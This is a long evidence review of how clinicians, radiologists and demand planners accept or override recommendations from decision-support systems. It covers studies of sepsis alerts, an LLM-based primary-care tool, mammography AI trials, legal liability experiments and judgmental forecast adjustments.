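A high override rate alone doesn't show that staff have alert fatigue. A nurse who checks every patient can have the same override rate as one who has stopped reading the alerts. To establish fatigue, a study would have to show that staff dismiss true alerts as readily as false ones, or that they respond less carefully to the same alert as the total number of alerts grows.

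Some evidence points towards alert fatigue. Park and colleagues cite research linking low acceptance to repeated, inappropriate alerts. Penda's developers found immediately that setting the warning threshold too low produced too many warnings, and they say clinicians may then start to ignore them. But both observations are also consistent with clinicians having correctly learned that an alert is usually wrong.

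The painkiller alerts are evidence that overriding does not inevitably become automatic. Clinicians overrode 40% of them in both 2020 and 2024, and no more than that in any year between. They also responded very differently depending on the patient's history, which they would not have done if they had dismissed every alert by reflex. However, there were only 2,361 alerts over five years, so these data are weak evidence about how staff respond on a ward where warnings appear all day.

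What a hospital should do depends on why staff override alerts. If they are overloaded, removing low-value alerts should help them notice the important ones. If they are rejecting alerts that are wrong for the patient, the hospital needs to fix the rules that trigger them. High override rates don't prove that alerts are worthless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% in hospitals with decision support, alongside override rates above 90%. Both are possible if the few alerts doctors accept include the important ones.

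### The Epic sepsis model

The medical-records software company Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent validation in 2021 found that the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and that only 12% of its flags were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

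The model was also least accurate when an alert would have been most useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. One likely reason is that the first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score rises and can trigger an alert, which she can ignore without harming the patient because she already suspects the infection.

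At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary. This isn't necessarily neglect, since only 12% of the model's flags were right in the 2021 validation. The 13% figure doesn't show whether staff acknowledged the right ones.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and calculated the first version's scores for comparison.

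| Results at the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the clinician's first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics. When it correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system.

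The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because it counted patients as septic only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so make the patient more likely to count as septic. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 10% to 30% of septic patients.

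According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saved lives.

### TREWS and the speed of response

Staff responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives results from five hospitals over two years. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, while studies of older alert criteria elsewhere had found sepsis in fewer than 20% of flagged patients. At clinicians' request, TREWS at one hospital alerted staff only after a sign of organ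 damage. This delayed warnings but probably reduced false alarms.

Adams and colleagues (2022) compared patients by how quickly clinicians responded to these alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they left the alert unaddressed. The review attributes this difference to acting on the alert, but the study did not assign patients to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

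A made-up example shows how this could produce the whole difference. Suppose 2,000 septic patients with similar records trigger an alert, and how quickly staff respond has no effect on who dies. Half the patients have obvious symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Staff confirm the alert within three hours for 80% of the obvious cases and 50% of the confusing ones. Among the 1,300 patients whose alerts are confirmed in that time, 180 die, or 13.8%. Among the other 700, 120 die, or 17.1%. The death rate is 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group only because more of its patients have obvious symptoms.

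Researchers can adjust statistically for differences that appear in the records, such as age and blood pressure, but not for a doctor's impression at the bedside. A slow response may also mean that the ward was busy and care was worse in other ways. But if staff hurry to the patients who look sickest, the fast group will have more deaths, which could hide a real benefit of responding quickly.

Faster treatment plausibly benefits patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality, though such research can suffer from the same bias. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a more reliable, randomised comparison, a Thai trial of a different machine learning alert in which 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within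 an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not of how many lives the extra speed saves.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the contrast between TREWS and Epic's first model to clinicians' role in designing TREWS, but acknowledges that the systems also differed in their data, targets and support from hospitals. Epic's second version has narrowed the gap in accuracy, but Wong and colleagues note that its AUC is still generally lower than those reported for TREWS and other leading sepsis models.

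### AI Consult: advice on request

Penda Health's AI Consult covers a much wider range of decisions than a sepsis score. It sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for feedback on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship.

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in 47% of visits between July and September that year. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that some clinicians skipped the advice because they felt confident about the case.

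Clinicians who asked for AI advice often made no use of it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. Often there was little to correct, since the reviewers found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes. But in 362 visits, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

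The reviewers judged that 115 responses contained harmful recommendations and that clinicians at least partly followed 67 (58%) of them. Agweyu and colleagues compare this with beneficial advice, which clinicians followed only 22% of the time. Taken at face value, clinicians overrode good advice far more often than bad advice, the opposite of what the break-even rule requires.

The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. The researchers re-examined the 37 responses with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow that advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow beneficial advice. Clinicians who were generally reluctant to change plans would therefore accept much of the harmful advice and little of the helpful advice, even if they couldn't tell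 the two apart. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm from the harmful recommendations.

### AI Consult as an automatic check

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to run in the background of every visit. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red warning is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge, but she can then continue without changing anything.

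Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates for the main study period, March and April 2025.

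| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

At these rates, the tool prevents one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. But the physicians were judging written notes, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the measured error rate could fall by more than care improved. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

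Penda tracked how often the last check in a visit was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings made almost no difference. By the end, it had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 13% afterwards.

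Between those two points, Penda coached clinicians, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool and told clinicians how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'. It also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings, so the change can't be attributed to coaching alone. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, so their unaddressed warnings reflected late note-taking as much as disagreement with the AI. Penda taught them to type during the visit.

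Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, though clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red result.

A low "left in red" rate is a good target only if the warnings are right. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. Errors were therefore more common where the warning was more severe, but the physicians found no significant error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so a clinician would have had little reason to defer to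 a red warning there.

OpenAI funded this study, helped analyze the data, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors were OpenAI employees. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased their scores, but the company had an interest in the result and also helped choose the measures and report the findings.

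### The randomised trial

A trial sponsored by PATH, a global health organisation, followed within days and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death.

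Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate an effect between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients.

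Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. The earlier study, in almost the same clinics, had ended only four days before the trial began, and clinicians who had used the tool for weeks could have kept the habits they picked up. This would make the two groups more alike.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved more clearly than the patients' health. Reviewers had 74% higher odds of rating the diagnosis as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the tool seems to have helped a patient. A clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She says she would normally have sent the child home, and she credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

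Six Kenyan family physicians, the trial's expert panel, also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed none of the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Since the panel thought so few of the warnings unsafe, in most of these cases the clinician probably did part of what the AI advised when the panel thought she should have done all of it. A log that recorded only whether the clinician had changed something would have shown these warnings as accepted.

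## How radiologists use AI in screening programmes and hospitals

Breast screening provides the largest record of how radiologists respond to AI at work. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms separately. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists usually discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About 6 in 1,000 women turn out to have cancer, so nearly every reading should be "normal".

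### Where AI enters the process

Screening programmes use AI in several ways, often in combination:

- **Sorting.** The AI scores each scan for risk, and the programme gives low-risk scans one reader instead of two.
- **Marking.** The AI highlights suspicious areas on the image.
- **Replacing a reader.** The AI takes the place of one of the two radiologists, and its flag counts as a reader's flag.
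- **Challenging a normal reading.** If a radiologist clears a scan that the AI scores as suspicious, an alert asks her to look again. Alternatively, the programme sends the case to a group discussion after both radiologists have cleared it, as Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe.

A mark or an alert works only if a radiologist acts on it. Sorting scans can affect the result even if nobody agrees with the AI, because it determines how many people look at each scan.

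### PRAIM: alerts that question a normal reading

The German PRAIM study recorded what radiologists did when an AI disagreed that a scan was normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A commercial system, Vara MG, scored every scan, but radiologists received its support only if they chose to read the scan in Vara's viewer.

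In the PRAIM study, the AI system tagged the least suspicious scans, 57% of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the scan without help. If she judged it normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and she had to decide whether to keep or change her reading. For these scans, the study therefore recorded the radiologist's own judgement before she saw the AI's advice, as laboratory experiments do.

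At least one reader used the viewer for 260,739 women.

| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist read the scan as normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her reading | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their reading after 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after such a change, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

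Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong, since the second reader could have flagged some of them. But 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the study estimated the total gain from AI at 1.0 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of that gain.

Disagreeing with a "normal" tag was much less productive. In the AI group, the scans of 8,032 women had this tag but still went to a group discussion. The programme recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Some of these cases came from readers who were not using the AI viewer, so not all of them were overrides. Recalling 1,885 women without cancer to find 20 cancers makes sense only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would accept that trade-off, though some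 of the 20 cancers might never have caused harm.

The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

The comparison between the two groups is less reliable than the counts of alerts, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better zoom tools and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. Switching left more of the suspicious scans in the control group. The researchers adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each scan.

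| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was higher with or without the adjustment, and this result held up in several further checks. The claim that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Some authors work for Vara, which is another reason to want a randomised trial.

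A confirmed cancer also does not always mean the alert helped the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating them does harm. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 30% of the cancers found through the safety net, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study.

### MASAI: sorting and advice together

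The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the AI's marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also told to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

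*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. These results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
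| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%, which was its aim, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases".

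The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial counted interval cancers as the cancers that screening missed, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Two randomly assigned groups of almost the same size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Ordinary screening would probably have found many of these 65 additional cancers in a later round, and finding those early may be valuable. Others may never have caused illness, and some of the difference may be chance. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help separate these explanations.

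Sorting the scans by risk saved work because about 90% of them had one reader instead of two. The extra cancers must have been found mainly because of what the radiologists knew and the instructions they followed, since removing a reader cannot by itself increase detection, and high-risk scans had two readers in both groups.

But the sorting also gave the radiologists information. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 before opening a scan can search it more carefully, and may find the cancer before displaying the AI's marks. The score could therefore have produced much of the gain without anyone changing a reading because of a mark. The instruction about the riskiest 1%, which told radiologists to follow the AI unless they had a clear reason not to, could also have contributed. It resembles Meehl's broken-leg rule.

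The trial can't separate these effects because all of them applied to the AI group at once. Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's scans so that it can compare high-risk scans that had two readers in both groups. Any difference in detection should then come from the score, the marks and the recall instruction, though the comparison won't show how much each contributed.

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole can work well. The same pool of radiologists read scans for the groups screened with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. But results for whole groups can't show whether radiologists were right when they rejected a particular AI mark.

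### ScreenTrustCAD: flags from the AI and from radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, compared how radiologists treated flags from an AI and from colleagues. The AI served as a third reader for 54,991 women. The two radiologists did not see its results when they read the scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If any of the three flagged a case, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results.

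| Who flagged the scan | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged by one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI, but those recalled were much less likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* also reports a gap for invasive cancer alone, which was found in 13% of recalled women flagged only by the AI and 3% of those flagged by one radiologist. Even when both radiologists flagged a scan, few of the recalled women had cancer if the AI had not flagged it.

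These figures suggest that the radiologists gave the AI's flags too little weight in their discussions, but they don't prove it. The radiologists recalled only the 4.6% of the AI's flags they found most convincing, and a stricter selection will usually contain a higher share of cancers. If they had recalled 14.2%, the cancer rate among the additional women might have been well below 22%. Judging whether they should have recalled more women requires the cancer rate among the next women they would have recalled, which can't be worked out from the average.

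Counting cancers per flag avoids part of this problem. Out of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, 46 would be recalled and about 10 would have a confirmed cancer. Out of 1,000 flagged by one radiologist, 142 would be recalled and about 5 would have a confirmed cancer. The AI's flags led to about twice as many confirmed cancers from about a third as many recalls. Both cancer counts could be too low, because there may also be cancers among the women who were not recalled, 954 in the AI group and 858 in the radiologist group.

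Distrust of AI may not fully explain the low recall rate. A radiologist who flags a scan can sometimes tell her colleagues what worried her, while an AI usually gives only a score or a mark. Two radiologists had also already cleared each scan that only the AI flagged, so its flag had to outweigh two human readings, whereas a flag from one radiologist had to outweigh only one.

According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, researchers used the same study to estimate that the AI and one radiologist would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more.

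### Dismissals that nobody checks

When a screening programme recalls a woman, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. If the programme dismisses an AI flag instead, she doesn't get those tests, and a missed cancer may go unnoticed until she falls ill or has her next mammogram, perhaps two years later.

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and the published study does not report how many of those women had cancer. If 2% did, the radiologists would have missed 23 cancers but been good at telling useful alerts from false ones, since 19% of the alerts they accepted led to a diagnosis. If 10% did, they would have missed 116 cancers, more than half the number that the accepted alerts helped to find. The available counts fit either case, so they can't be used to calculate the break-even ratio. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected alerts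 after two to three years of follow-up, and Dembrower's team planned a similar check on interval cancers in ScreenTrustCAD.

Follow-up will only partly solve the problem. A cancer diagnosed 18 months after a dismissed alert may have been too small to see at the time, or it may be in a different part of the breast from the AI's mark. A woman without a diagnosis may have a slow-growing cancer that nobody has found. Researchers would need to go back to the original images and compare the position of each later cancer with the area the AI flagged.

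Researchers who study old scans don't have to wait for later diagnoses, because these are already known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's system, found that the AI detected 25% of interval cancers on mammograms from British screening services. The original readers had cleared these mammograms, and the cancers were diagnosed later. But the result doesn't show how many of these cancers the AI would have helped to catch in practice, because a radiologist or a panel might have dismissed its flags.

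The delay also distorts what radiologists learn from experience. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm soon sees the negative test results, but if she dismisses a correct flag, she usually hears nothing and feels as if she had been right. She may come to think the AI is less useful than it is.

### What three departments did with unexplained results

Screening records show what a radiologist decided, but not whether she considered the AI's result carefully. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied this by observing 40 radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses in a large American teaching hospital over ten months, starting in January 2019. In three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening an AI tool's result, which came without an explanation. The AI's result differed from the radiologist's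 opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

Chest radiologists looking for lung cancer on CT scans investigated their disagreements with the AI. They zoomed in on the area it had marked, moved through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. The AI marked three spots that one radiologist had not identified as nodules (small growths in the lung). After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist was so used to the tool that when it failed to load, she messaged and then phoned a technician before finishing the case.

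Breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They also kept their own suspicions when the AI had marked nothing. They saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on each. After years of unhelpful marks, many thought the tool only added work.

Radiologists estimated bone age, or how mature a child's skeleton was, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook's standard images for each year of age. The AI gave more precise answers than this method allowed, such as "11 years 8 months". The radiologists then checked the X-ray against the textbook again but rarely found a reason to change their minds.

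Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists regularly used the AI's results. These radiologists worried about missing nodules and believed that the AI noticed things they overlooked. They had more time to investigate than the breast radiologists. They also had many images to check in each CT scan, while the bone-age radiologists had one X-ray. The explanation may therefore be partly practical, since a radiologist can evaluate an unexplained mark if she can examine the same spot another way.

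The tools may also have differed in quality. Published research had found each about as accurate as radiologists, but that doesn't show how often their marks were useful at this hospital. If most of the breast tool's marks were false alarms, dismissing them quickly may have been sensible. Because the study covered one hospital and one tool per department, it can't separate the effects of differences in tool quality from those of time pressure or the type of image. The researchers also lacked long-term results, so they could not tell whether the dismissals helped or harmed patients.

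Radiologists in all three departments opened the AI's results, so they would have looked alike in a usage log. In many of their overrides, though, the breast radiologists came close to ignoring the AI.

### Legal liability

One chest radiologist in the study pointed out that she remained responsible for the diagnosis whatever the AI found. A radiologist who rejects a correct flag also leaves a record that a lawyer can use against her. Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment to test how jurors might react, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment.

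More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found.

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
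| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Liability gives radiologists a reason to agree with an AI that flags something, even if they think the AI is probably wrong. Agreeing with a "normal" result seems to protect them much less, unless jurors also learn how often such results are wrong. Liability should therefore push radiologists towards more recalls and follow-up tests, because the experiment concerned missed disease and not unnecessary tests on healthy people.

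The participants were not radiologists, so the experiment shows that an incentive exists but not how it affects diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues observed breast radiologists who worked under American law and still dismissed most of the AI's marks. Time pressure and a low opinion of the tool may have mattered more to them than the risk of a lawsuit, or they may not have thought about how a rejected mark would look in court.

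The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and uses AI may also affect liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up study by Bernstein's team with nearly 300 mock jurors. The radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and jurors reacted differently depending on whether she had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it or had used a "double-read" workflow. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether double-reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

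## How demand planners and merchants change computer forecasts

Researchers can check a demand planner's changes much more easily than a radiologist's dismissals of AI recommendations. Many companies keep the computer's forecast, the planner's version and the actual sales for thousands of products, so researchers can tell whether each change made the forecast more accurate.

### From forecast to sales figure

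*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual routine in companies that make or sell goods. Software produces a first forecast for each product, and planners then adjust it, officially to allow for exceptional events such as promotions. The company uses the final forecast to decide how much to make or order, and sales figures later show whether the software's forecast or the adjusted one was closer.

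A common way to score forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. It expresses each forecast's error as a percentage of actual sales, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low, and then averages these percentages. Forecast value added is the improvement from the planner's changes. Measured with MAPE, it is the computer's average error minus the planner's.

| Product | Computer's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Computer's error | Planner's error |
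|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 485 | 500 | 20.0% | 3.0% |
| B | 600 | 650 | 580 | 3.4% | 12.1% |
| C | 180 | 230 | 200 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Average | | | | 11.1% | 10.0% |

The figures for product B come from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), which calls this a wrong-sided adjustment. The planner raised a forecast that was already too high, which always makes the error larger. She was right to raise the forecast for product C, but she raised it too far. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the original error. The computer's forecast for C was 20 units too low, so any increase of less than 40 would have helped, but she added 50. Two of her three changes made the forecast worse, but her forecast value added is still 1.1 percentage points because the change to A helped so much.

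MAPE penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. A forecast of 100 units has an error of 100% if the company sells 50 but only 33% if it sells 150, although it is off by 50 units both times. Sales are also an imperfect measure of demand. If a shop sells all 100 units it had in stock, a planner who forecast 130 may have been right about demand.

### Sixty thousand forecasts in four companies

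Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers reviewed the forecasts.

On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, despite having expensive forecasting software. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer's four forecasters adjusted only about 8%, but they had to produce more than 26,000 forecasts each week. Since its rate was so low, the retailer must count for little in the 75% average.

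At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced MAPE by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Large changes helped more than small ones, and downward changes helped more than upward ones. Small changes made little difference at best, and Fildes and colleagues reported in 2009 that such changes often made forecasts less accurate. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. If planners had made only their downward changes, MAPE would have fallen by more than 20 points.

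This last figure may partly reflect the way MAPE penalises high forecasts. However, upward changes also did worse when Fildes and Goodwin used the median error, which a few very large percentages can't distort. The share of changes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on MAPE.

A company can't ban all upward changes, because promotions and price cuts do raise sales. Planners also might not do better by making their changes bigger. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes work because senior managers will notice if one goes badly wrong, so planners tend to make them only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Doubling all her small changes would not give a planner better information.

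### Optimism, tweaks and explanations for everything

Fildes and Goodwin attribute most of the harmful upward changes to optimism. Planners hear about a promotion from the sales and marketing staff who are running it, and seem to absorb their colleagues' enthusiasm. The researchers also considered whether planners had only misjudged the timing, expecting a promotion to raise sales sooner than it did, but found no evidence of this.

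Planners may also raise some forecasts for political reasons. *Judgmental Interventions*, a chapter in a book on forecasting software, says that a forecast of falling sales can displease senior managers or lead to a cut in the department's budget. The planner is safer raising the forecast and hoping that everyone has forgotten it when the sales figures arrive. This looks the same in the records as sincere optimism, but it needs a different remedy. Showing planners how often they have been too optimistic might help those who don't realise it, but a planner who is protecting a budget already knows that the forecast is too high.

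Many of the small changes seemed to have little to do with the product. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters sometimes changed a number slightly to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early and accept the later ones as they get tired. This is only an anecdote, but a company could easily check it against its own records.

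Planners could also explain almost any movement in a sales graph. In one of the paper's illustrations, a forecaster says that sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase. When asked why customers hadn't stocked up before the previous year's increase, the forecaster blames high interest rates and uncertainty. Someone who can explain both outcomes afterwards may feel able to predict the next one, even if much of the movement was random.

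Some companies also gave their software little sales history. The forecasters at one company never used data more than three years old, because they thought the trends had been different then, and some companies used only the last six months. This makes forecast value added harder to interpret. If a company's choices weaken the computer's forecast, its planners can score well just by correcting some of the resulting errors.

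Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to record a reason for every change and to review what went wrong after a large error. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they studied did so effectively. Without a record, a company can see that a large upward change was wrong, but not whether a promotion failed, was cancelled or never existed.

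### When a forecast is really a stock target

When the retailer's forecasters raised the computer forecasts, they increased the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 32% to 65%, and 83% of these upward changes were either too large or in the wrong direction.

However, the forecasters were often trying to estimate how much stock would meet all but the most extreme demand. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out. If the product then sold 500, the researchers counted a 10% error, even though the shops had the spare stock the forecasters intended.

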